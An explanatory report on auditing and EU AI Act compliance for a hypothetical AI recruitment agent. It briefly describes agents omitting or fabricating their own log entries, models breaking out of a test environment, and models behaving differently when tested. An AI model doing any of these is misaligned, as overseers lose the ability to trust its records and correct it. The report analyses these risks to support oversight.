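Even a complete log may not be enough to answer a lawyer's question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that answering a yes-or-no question about particular events requires a record that labels events with the categories the law uses, such as "health data". The record must also show the relation on which the answer depends, for example that one message came from another or that a permission was still valid.

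Janssen works through four questions that a plain list of actions, times and permissions leaves open:

- **Did protected data leave the organisation?** The list shows that the agent sent an email. It doesn't show that the attachment was a medical certificate or that the recipient was an outsider.
- **Could a person have intervened?** The list shows that the email went out, but not who had the authority to stop it or how long they had. On 14 March, a recruiter would have had about a second.
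- **Did an information barrier hold?** The list shows what each agent read and sent, but not whether the second agent's message used what the first had read.
- **Was the permission valid at that moment?** The list shows that the agent used it, but not whether somebody had withdrawn it the day before or what it covered.

In Janssen's example of a barrier, one agent can read confidential papers about a company takeover and another can message a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, and only the flow of information between the agents is a breach. In hiring, one agent might handle requests for disability adjustments while another scores the interviews. If a rejected applicant alleged that her disability affected her score, the employer would need a record of whether anything from her request had reached the scoring agent.

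Janssen's legal argument for such labels and links rests on Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires them. A company whose logs meet Article 12 may therefore still be unable to show that anyone could have stopped a particular email. Recording more of the same data wouldn't help much, because the extra unlabelled entries would lack the same information.

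The core of this argument is close to a truism, since no record can settle a question that depends on information it lacks. Investigators can also use other records, such as the applicant database, which might show that the attachment was a medical certificate even if the agent's log did not. A more useful question is how often ordinary logs fall short in practice, and Janssen has designed an experiment to study it. One panel of experts would get plain logs, a second would get logs with links between events, and a third would get logs with both links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, Janssen's criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen's July 2026 report contains no results.

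Janssen acknowledges that the criterion has limits. Labels can be wrong, and a dishonest company can write false ones. The criterion also applies only to particular events. Even perfect records of a single interview couldn't show whether the recruitment agent treats second-language applicants unfairly, because that is a statistical question about many interviews.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

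An employer facing a discrimination claim has a reason to alter its logs in its own favor. A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry has a hash, a short number that a formula calculates from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry also changes the hashes that should follow it.

In a toy version, the log contains the scores 74, 41 and 66. Each hash is calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 3, adding the score, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder.

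1. The chain starts at 0. For the first score, 0 × 3 + 74 = 74, so the hash is 74.
2. For the second score, 74 × 3 + 41 = 263. Dividing by 97 leaves 69.
3. For the third score, 69 × 3 + 66 = 273. Dividing by 97 leaves 79.

If someone later changes the 41 to 61, anyone who recalculates the chain will get 89 instead of 69 for the second entry and 42 instead of 79 for the third, and every later hash will change too. The toy formula is easy to get around, because adding 97 to a score leaves its hash unchanged. Real formulas, such as SHA-256, produce numbers so long and irregular that in practice nobody can find a substitute entry with the same hash.

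A company that controls the whole log can still cheat by changing the score and recalculating everything after it. The new chain of 74, 89 and 42 is consistent. To prevent this, the company has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the provider sends it to the employer every midnight, the employer has 79 on file and will notice that 42 doesn't match. Entries made since the last midnight remain unprotected.

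Even with an outside copy, a hash chain does not prove that the log was complete or true when the system wrote it. If the agent sends an email and never logs it, the chain has no gap. If the agent's software records that a recruiter approved a rejection when no one did, the chain preserves the false entry. CEN's draft defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, so a company that advertises the integrity of its hash-chained logs may be claiming more than the chain can prove.

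In *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the logs that an agent's own software keeps. A hash chain over those logs flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

### Checking that a person approves every email

Companies often claim that a person approves every email their agent sends. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until the company specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or leaves it undecidable.

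In Zhao's hypothetical case, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The rewritten claim is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had first approved a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment. The agent, the firm's permission server and its mail gateway each keep a separate log. The table shows how the verdict on the claim depends on which records survive.

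| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| For one email, all three logs agree, and the server shows an earlier approval | This email complied, but the rest of March still needs checking |
| For another, the agent logged a click on "confirm" in its chat window, but the complete server log has no permission | The evidence contradicts the claim |
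| For another, no surviving record shows a permission, and the firm has lost the server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, and the gateway lists four from the same account | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the account |

One proven exception contradicts the claim, but supporting it takes evidence about every email. Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never provide that support. For example, an agent might send three approved emails in March and log them all. It might instead send those three and a fourth, unapproved email that it leaves out of the log. The logs are identical, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the fourth email was never in the log.

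To support the claim, a company needs a second record that the agent does not write, kept by a system that every email must pass through, such as the gateway. It also needs an independent record of approval for the specific recipient and content. A record of a click in the agent's own window isn't enough, because the agent's software wrote it.

The employer using the recruitment agent could apply this to the claim that a recruiter approves every rejection. Recruiters would approve rejections in a system separate from the agent, and the gateway would record each email, including its text. Recruiters could approve a list of 40 names and the exact wording of the email at once, which would be just as easy to check as separate approvals. Zhao notes that approving every action separately may encourage people to click without reading. The agent should also have its own email account, so that nobody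 can confuse its messages with a recruiter's.

None of these records can show what the recruiter understood when approving the list. Zhao's proof assumes that the second record is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent, which is difficult to arrange in a small firm where one person runs both. It also assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them, so it does not cover the fabrications in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Zhao did not test the method on a real agent.

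### Full logs and data protection

The records that best explain a rejection are also the most intrusive. An interview transcript may mention an illness, a divorce or a dispute with a former manager. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. The AI Act leaves that law in force (Article 2(7), Omnibus text on EUR-Lex). Logs are also a target for attackers, and Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure them separately from the agent.

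An employer can reduce the intrusion in several ways, each of which makes some later question harder to answer.

| Option | For the recruitment agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Log scores, tool calls and versions, but leave out the transcript | Nobody can check whether the agent misread an applicant's language |
| Pseudonyms | Replace names with codes and keep the key separately | Details in the transcript may still identify people, and losing the key makes complaints impossible to trace |
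| Tiered access | Recruiters see scores; only complaint handlers and auditors see transcripts | Investigations take longer, and recruiters are less likely to notice mistakes themselves |
| Deletion dates | Delete transcripts after six months | Applicants who complain later have no evidence |

Deletion dates greatly affect how many people a leak could harm. An employer that conducts 20,000 interviews a year holds about 10,000 transcripts at any time if it keeps each for six months, and 40,000 if it keeps each for two years.

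Minimisation can also hide discrimination, because nobody can compare ethnic groups' scores without data on ethnicity, and data protection law restricts its use especially tightly. The Omnibus adds an Article 4a that lets providers, and in some cases deployers, use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

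Deleting an old transcript from a hash-chained log also makes the chain fail its check. The provider can avoid this by storing transcripts separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. Short entries such as scores could still be recovered from their hashes after deletion, since anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and find the match. Combining each score with a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the provider deletes the random number along with the score.

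The hardest choice is how long to keep transcripts. CEN's draft supports a long period, because a lost job is hard to undo and applicants may learn the reason late, while data protection law supports a short one. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months, but data protection law can override it, so it doesn't settle how long the period should be.

A reasonable compromise would be to delete most transcripts after six months, keep an applicant's transcript until the dispute is over if they complain, and keep the short entries on tool calls for longer under pseudonyms. The exception for complaints helps only applicants who know they have something to complain about. The employer could help by stating in every rejection that an agent conducted the interview, when the transcript will be deleted, and which recruiter can review it before then.

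## Self-assessment of compliance and the regulator's check

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system in the EU, someone has to check its risk management, tests and records against the AI Act's requirements. In most cases the provider does this itself and doesn't need anyone's approval. It signs a declaration that the system complies and registers it in an EU database. Authorities can check the system afterwards, order corrections and impose fines.

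### Who assesses which system

The Act calls the first step a conformity assessment. For some systems, a notified body must do this assessment. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. The table follows the text of the rule in the European Commission's *Article 43*.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|
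| Stand-alone uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or equivalent specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the product's own law; often a notified body |

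According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management, and continues to monitor the quality management afterward. The European standards on risk management and logging are unfinished, so a provider of face-recognition software could not yet apply them in full and would need a notified body to assess its system. The recruitment agent's provider assesses its own system whether or not it follows any standard.

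A high-risk product does not always get an outside assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. In the Omnibus, the European Union confirmed that manufacturers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

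The Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other stand-alone uses without a new law from Parliament and the Council. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified notified bodies.

### Assessing the recruitment agent

The self-assessment procedure is called internal control. It consists of three checks, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*.

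1. **Quality management.** The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. For the recruitment agent, it might look for a written rule on who may change the scoring instructions and which tests they must then repeat.
2. **Technical documentation.** The provider examines the documentation to see whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, logging and human oversight. Suppose the documentation estimates that 25 of 3,000 second-language applicants a year will wrongly miss the cut-off. That is 0.8%, within the provider's own limit of 1%, but the reviewer should also check that the tests support the estimate.
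3. **Consistency.** The provider verifies that the design and development process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation. Suppose the documentation describes an email tool that sends only fixed messages, but the finished agent can write its own. A reviewer who tries the tool will notice, but one who only reads the file may not.

The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the agent's compliance, and adds the CE marking. It registers itself and the agent in the EU database. It also keeps the technical documentation, which no outsider has to read unless an authority asks for it.

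Annex VI does not require the reviewer to be independent of the developers, so the engineer who built the email tool could also approve it. A careful provider would choose someone from another team and give that person the power to stop the release. It would also record the problems the reviewer found and how the developers fixed them.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. An exception covers systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The recruitment agent doesn't learn from its interviews, so a planned switch to a newer language model would not clearly qualify.

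### The quality management system

A quality management system is a company's written policies, procedures and instructions for making sure its products meet their requirements. It covers how the company works, while the conformity assessment covers one AI system. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include a compliance strategy with procedures for managing modifications, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17* also lists the risk management system and monitoring after release.

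If a developer wants to replace the recruitment agent's interview instructions, a good procedure requires a second person to review the new text, the team to repeat the tests for each group of applicants, and someone to decide whether the change is substantial and record why. Without a procedure, the developer might upload the new version without these checks.

The European Union's Omnibus states that providers' effort should be proportionate to their size, without lowering the level of protection. Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies may meet some elements in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. Spain's AESIA has published a guide to quality management that includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

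### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286:2026 is a European standard for the quality management that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that it is the first standard published in support of the Act. It applies to any sector and is mainly for companies that market high-risk systems or put them into service.

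The citation gives providers that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose the recruitment agent's provider has followed the standard, but an authority doubts that it controls changes properly. The authority then has to show that the provider's procedure doesn't satisfy Article 17, whereas the provider would otherwise have to show that it does.

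The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that an annex to the standard links to its clauses, as the law firm CMS explained when the standard was a draft. EN 18286 covers quality management, so a provider that follows it gets no presumption that its agent scores applicants fairly or keeps adequate logs. Other standards, such as the unfinished prEN 18228 on risk management, address those subjects.

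### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is different

Many companies already advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, but the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The standard's goals and definition of risk differ from the Act's, so the European Commission requested a separate European standard for quality management.

BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. BSI sells EN 18286, so it has a financial interest in finding gaps, but its comparison is specific enough to check.

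| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing equivalent |
| Design checks and validation for each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, with controls it can select |
| Data management procedures | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of the system after release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
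| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing equivalent |

The certificate still has some value to an employer choosing a recruitment agent, because an outside auditor has at least examined how the provider manages AI. A provider can claim the presumption under EN 18286 without an outside audit, so the employer should ask which standard a provider follows and who checked that it does.

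### From legal text to checks

Neither Article 17 nor the three steps in Annex VI specify exactly what a reviewer should examine. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap by sorting the Act's duties under 11 headings. Seven are the requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and the others are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. Under these headings they list 66 ways to verify compliance, most based on technical standards, an auditors' manual or data protection law.

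Each method is either a control, which examines a procedure or safeguard, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. Each also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. One control, for example, is confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time. A recruiter might be able to stop the recruitment agent's interview but not an email it sends within a second.

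Only 13 of the 66 methods are tests, and none of them concern record-keeping. A reviewer following the list would confirm that the recruitment agent has a logging system, but would not have to try reconstructing a disputed rejection from the logs. The list includes a test of fairness between protected groups but sets no maximum gap, so the provider would still have to choose one.

Some methods, such as an independent ethics committee and tamper-evident logs, go beyond what the Act requires, so a provider that lacks them has not necessarily broken it. Buscemi and colleagues describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. They illustrate it with software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by Scania, a much narrower task than interviewing people.

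*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) contains questions for systems much closer to the recruitment agent. The team, which included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, considered a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and make a shortlist. They divided Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 checklist items with 488 questions. The table paraphrases three of the questions and applies them to the invented example.

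| Question | Why it matters for the recruitment agent | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which languages does the system support, and how did you check any translation? | It may mistake simple sentences for lack of skill | Separate test results for applicants who write in a second language |
| Which outputs or patterns do you treat as signs of risk? | It may reject people who scored above the cut-off | An automatic alert for every such rejection, and a record of who responds |
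| Which errors in outside systems could make yours fail? | The language model's developer may update the model and change the scores | A contract that requires notice of updates, and tests to repeat after each one |

At half an hour per question, the full set would take one person about six weeks, which is a lot for a small company but modest for a system that assesses 20,000 people a year. The questions have no pass marks, and Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation to future work. The set also needs updating, because one question refers to Article 10(5), which the Omnibus replaced with Article 4a.

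The hardest question is whether the provider can see the whole computation behind a score. The provider can analyse which features of an application influenced the score if the model is open. If the model is closed, the provider cannot inspect it, but can still remove a detail from a CV and see whether the score changes.

The law adds to this difficulty because developers of general-purpose models must keep detailed technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, but need to give companies that build on their models only a less detailed version. The recruitment agent's provider may therefore have to sign a declaration without information that a regulator could obtain. The written agreement that the Act requires between the two companies could secure that information, but a small software company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

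### What authorities can demand

Article 74, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets national market surveillance authorities demand full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data. They can also request the logs under the provider's control. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

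Suppose an authority investigates the rejection email that the recruitment agent sent to an applicant who had scored above the cut-off. The technical documentation describes a tool that sends only fixed messages, but the log contains a message the agent wrote itself. The authority can establish this discrepancy by comparing the two records, without the source code. The code would be even less useful for explaining a low score, because the language model produces the scores.

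If the authority can't finish an investigation because it can't get information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. Under Article 75, the AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also use these records. Under the European Union's Omnibus, these bodies now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. They keep any powers they already had to ask companies directly. An equality body investigating the recruitment agent could therefore compare the provider's fairness tests with the employer's interview records.

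### The AI Office's larger role

The Omnibus puts the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of most agents made by the same corporate group as their model. National authorities remain responsible for some systems, such as those in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

If the developer of the language model sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while a national authority would still supervise an unrelated employer that used the agent. A national authority that suspected the developer of a breach could ask the AI Office to act, and the office would have four months to say whether it would do so.

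The European Union lets the AI Office enter these companies' premises, copy records, question staff, order access to a system and appoint outside auditors. The office can also order a company to retain data, which could stop the company from deleting logs after six months. If a company offers to correct a problem, the office can make that commitment binding.

A company that refuses to comply may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, that is €50,000 a day.

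The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. These powers do not make it the supervisor of every product built on such a model.

### How large are the fines?

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The often-cited 7% maximum, or €35 million, is for prohibited practices such as certain forms of social scoring. Giving authorities incorrect information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%.

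For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the Omnibus extends this rule to small mid-caps. If the recruitment agent's provider has 200 staff and a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine for breaching a high-risk duty is €1.2 million. A company with the same turnover and 800 staff would be too large for the rule and could be fined €15 million.

Authorities can also order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. For a small company with only one product, withdrawal could be worse than the fine.

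### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states were due to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The number has probably risen since, but on 6 August B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor, although the transparency rules already applied. Spain already has a supervisor, AESIA.

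Information on regulators' staff is patchy. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people in July. Those people examine frontier models, so the figure is little help in estimating how many inspectors will be available for hiring tools in countries such as Portugal or Poland.

The duties of providers of stand-alone high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, so there are no cases on them yet. It is too early to know how strictly authorities will read a provider's self-assessment or how often they will ask to see one.

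### Should companies grade themselves?

The main criticism of this arrangement is that the provider decides whether its system is high-risk, sets its own limits for acceptable risk and then judges whether it has met them. A mistake at any stage can go unnoticed. The provider also has a financial reason to reach a favourable conclusion, since a failed assessment delays sales.

EU law has long let manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves, and defenders of self-assessment can cite this as precedent. An agent's errors are usually harder to notice than a fault in a toaster, however, so fewer complaints reach the authorities. A rejected applicant, for example, seldom learns that an agent misread her answers.

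*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised the use of private bodies for outside assessment because these bodies have contracts with the providers they assess. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names. Their main objection concerns AI in regulated products. The Act classes such a system as high-risk based partly on whether existing product law requires an outside assessment, which they argue gives too little weight to the risks that AI adds.

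Fines could make providers more careful, but only if checks are frequent enough. Suppose an authority can examine 40 of the 400 high-risk systems on its market each year, chosen at random. The recruitment agent's provider would then have a one-in-ten chance of being checked each year. Even if every check of a non-compliant system led to the maximum fine of €1.2 million, the expected cost of ignoring the rules would be €120,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of following them. Authorities can instead concentrate on systems that attract complaints or affect many people, which makes checks of those systems more likely.

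### Private standards and public rights

Under the presumption of conformity, an authority that disagrees with a cited standard has to prove its case against a provider that followed the standard. This strengthens Fraser and Bello y Villarino's objection that industry-dominated standards bodies should not settle questions about rights on their own.

Other groups do have some access to the drafting of standards. Seventeen organisations, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the network of national equality bodies, can comment on drafts, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission also reviews each standard against the Act before citing it.

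These are real safeguards, but commenting on a draft gives less influence than deciding what goes into it. The objection matters less for EN 18286 than for the standards still to come. A rule that a second person must approve changes to the recruitment agent is mostly a matter of good management, but the draft risk management standard lets the provider decide how many applicants the agent may wrongly reject, which is a question about the applicants' rights.

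### Staff, skills and the delay

Checking an agent requires people who can read logs, design tests and recognise discrimination. The EU's Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on the EU budget. The office can recover the costs of its work on proven breaches from the companies responsible. National authorities can pay for advice from the EU's scientific panel.

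More staff will not help if authorities don't hear about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Authorities are much less likely to hear about an unfair score in one job interview.

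The delay until December 2027 gives member states time to appoint and train inspectors. Until then, the recruitment agent's provider does not have to carry out even the internal control procedure. But an employer buying the agent now can require in the contract that the provider complete the three checks in Annex VI and let the employer's own reviewer see the results.

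## Planning and judging an independent audit

An employer's own reviewer is hardly neutral about an agent the employer uses every day, and an outside auditor has less reason to be lenient. The AI Act does not require an independent audit of hiring tools. Under Article 43 the provider assesses them itself, although *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists them among the systems that notified bodies evaluate. Suppose, then, that the employer and the provider of the recruitment agent agree in their contract to have an outside firm audit the agent's work in 2028. All the figures for this audit are invented.

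### The claim and the criteria

The claim that "our agent is fair" is too vague to audit. The parties first have to agree on the exact claim, the period, the records and the rule for reaching a verdict, as in Zhao's example of approved emails. Here the claim is that in 2028, fewer than 1 in 100 applicants who wrote in a second language wrongly fell below the cut-off, which means fewer than 30 people if there are 3,000 such applicants a year.

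The limit is the provider's own risk acceptability criterion, so the auditor should ask whether it is strict enough before testing against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors be able to set metrics and criteria themselves instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked. The paper's proposals are for developers of the most capable models, but this one suits a hiring tool just as well.

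The word "wrongly" also needs a definition. The auditor could have two experienced recruiters read a transcript without seeing the agent's score, and count a fault if both would have put the applicant above the cut-off. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, because the recruiters may also mistake simple sentences for lack of skill. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties organisation, notes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

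CDT's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that badly designed assessment can miss the most important ways in which risk arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. An employer can act on these warnings by requiring the auditor to examine how recruiters use the scores as well as how the agent produces them. The audit must also cover lost interviews and discrimination, not only data leaks, and applicants must be able to read the result.

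### Three kinds of check

*Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* points out that people use the word "audit" for very different activities. An auditor may check that procedures exist, check that staff follow them, or test how the system behaves. The recruitment agent could pass both procedural checks and still fail the test of its behavior.

| Check | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
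| Do the procedures exist? | Reads the rule that a second person must approve every change to the interview instructions and repeat the fairness tests | Pass: the rule was in force all year |
| Do staff follow them? | Picks 15 of the year's 26 changes and looks for the approval and the test results | Pass: all 15 have both |
| How does the agent behave? | Submits 200 pairs of made-up applications with the same facts, one in fluent English and one in short, simple sentences | Fail: in 31 pairs, only the fluent version scored above the cut-off |

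The provider's developers had written the answers for their fairness tests themselves. To imitate people writing in a second language, they added spelling mistakes to fluent answers, but the agent ignored the mistakes. The staff followed the procedure every time, but the procedure could not detect this fault.

An agent can also do well in the paired test when nobody follows the procedure for changes, and the next change may then make its performance worse. An employer should therefore want all three checks and find out which ones a supplier's existing certificate covers.

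A SOC 2 report, which many software companies show to customers, covers a company's controls and belongs to the first two kinds. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a new American service that combines SOC 2 with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a company that sells such services, but the combination makes sense. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rubric that rates a developer's process separately from the quality of the resulting system, so a well-documented process can't make up for a poor system.

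### Who may do it?

There is no general licence for auditing AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the wider field that includes auditing, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Desai argues that neither engineers who test models nor accountants who examine controls are automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system. The team auditing the recruitment agent would also need someone who understands discrimination in hiring. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several firms could work together when one lacks the necessary skills.

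Competent auditors may still go easy on a client they can't afford to lose. Suppose a firm charges a provider €60,000 for an audit and also sells it €300,000 of consulting a year. An unwelcome finding could lose the firm consulting income worth five times its audit fee. If the firm's consultants also designed the provider's procedure for testing changes, auditors who found that the procedure had failed would have to report the failure of their own colleagues' work.

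In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the frontier companies they evaluate, to keep full editorial control, and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They also say the companies must not own or govern the evaluators.

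Such conditions do not settle who chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by developers or vendors they selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Politicians and companies also disagree about who should choose the auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting each developer hire its own auditor instead of using government-licensed evaluators. Fathom is not neutral, because it campaigns for licensed verifiers.

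In the example, the employer could choose the auditor from a list the provider has accepted, and the provider could pay the full fee to a third party before the work starts. The employer is not entirely neutral either, since an adverse report could help rejected applicants sue it. It would be better for a group of customers or a public body to choose the auditor, if one were available.

Conflicts of interest can also involve individual auditors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question on whether evaluators also work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none on recent jobs or pending offers. In an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, the answer to this question was "No" even though one evaluator was talking to Anthropic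 about a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AEF-1 contains a general duty to disclose conflicts, so the gap is in its specific questions. That gap still matters because people filling in a checklist tend to answer only what is on it. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. For the recruitment agent, the contract should exclude any audit firm controlled by a rival maker of hiring software. It could also bar the auditors from working for the provider for two years after the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend such cooling-off periods in both directions.

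An auditor's hope of being hired again is the hardest pressure to remove. Disclosure forms can't deal with it, because the provider hasn't offered anything to disclose. A three-year contract that the provider can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would weaken it. The signatories of the open letter want funding that continues after such a finding, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

Auditors may also need protection from the developer of the recruitment agent's underlying language model. To test the agent properly, they may have to provoke the model into misbehaving, which could break the developer's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven top developers of generative AI and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The agent's provider should therefore get the model developer's written permission before the audit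 starts.

### What may the auditor see?

The evidence available to auditors depends on their access. The table shows what four kinds of access would add for the recruitment agent.

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the agent scores made-up applicants, including pairs that differ in one detail | What it did to real applicants, and whether they met the same version |
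| Logs and documents | What the agent did, which version did it and whether staff followed procedures | Actions that nobody logged, and why the model gave a particular score |
| Model internals | Weaknesses that ordinary questions may not expose, and some of the causes of a score | How the employer uses the scores |
| Staff | Habits that leave no record, such as ignoring everyone below the cut-off | Anything that staff don't know or won't admit |

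An informative audit needs at least query (black-box) access, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Query access yields evidence about the actual system, works with any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, because some models can recognise when they are being tested, and the provider could give the auditor a different version from the one it deploys.

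Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. Auditors with access to a model's internal values can calculate which inputs are likely to make it fail instead of guessing. They can also briefly retrain a copy to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. Information about the model's training and earlier tests helps them decide where to look.

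The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since a minimum can be necessary and still not be enough. For the recruitment agent, the most valuable addition would probably be the logs, which record what happened to real people. The model's internals would matter more if an auditor suspected that the model behaved well only during tests, but its developer controls them and may refuse to share them.

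Developers have reasons to limit access. Someone who copied a model's weights could run it without paying and remove its safeguards, and documents may reveal trade secrets or customers' data. To reduce these risks, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share, but if the audited company controls that AI, the summary might leave out something the auditor needs.

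GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends that evaluators work inside frontier companies with access similar to an employee's. This could reveal more, and it could also be more secure because the company can apply its own security controls. It would be excessive for a hiring tool, but two days at the employer's office would be enough for an auditor to notice that recruiters never open applications below the cut-off.

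The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, describes one type of external assessment in which outsiders mainly supply expertise or extra staff for a developer's own testing. This can make a model safer, but a customer shouldn't treat it as an audit, because it isn't meant to check the developer's claims.

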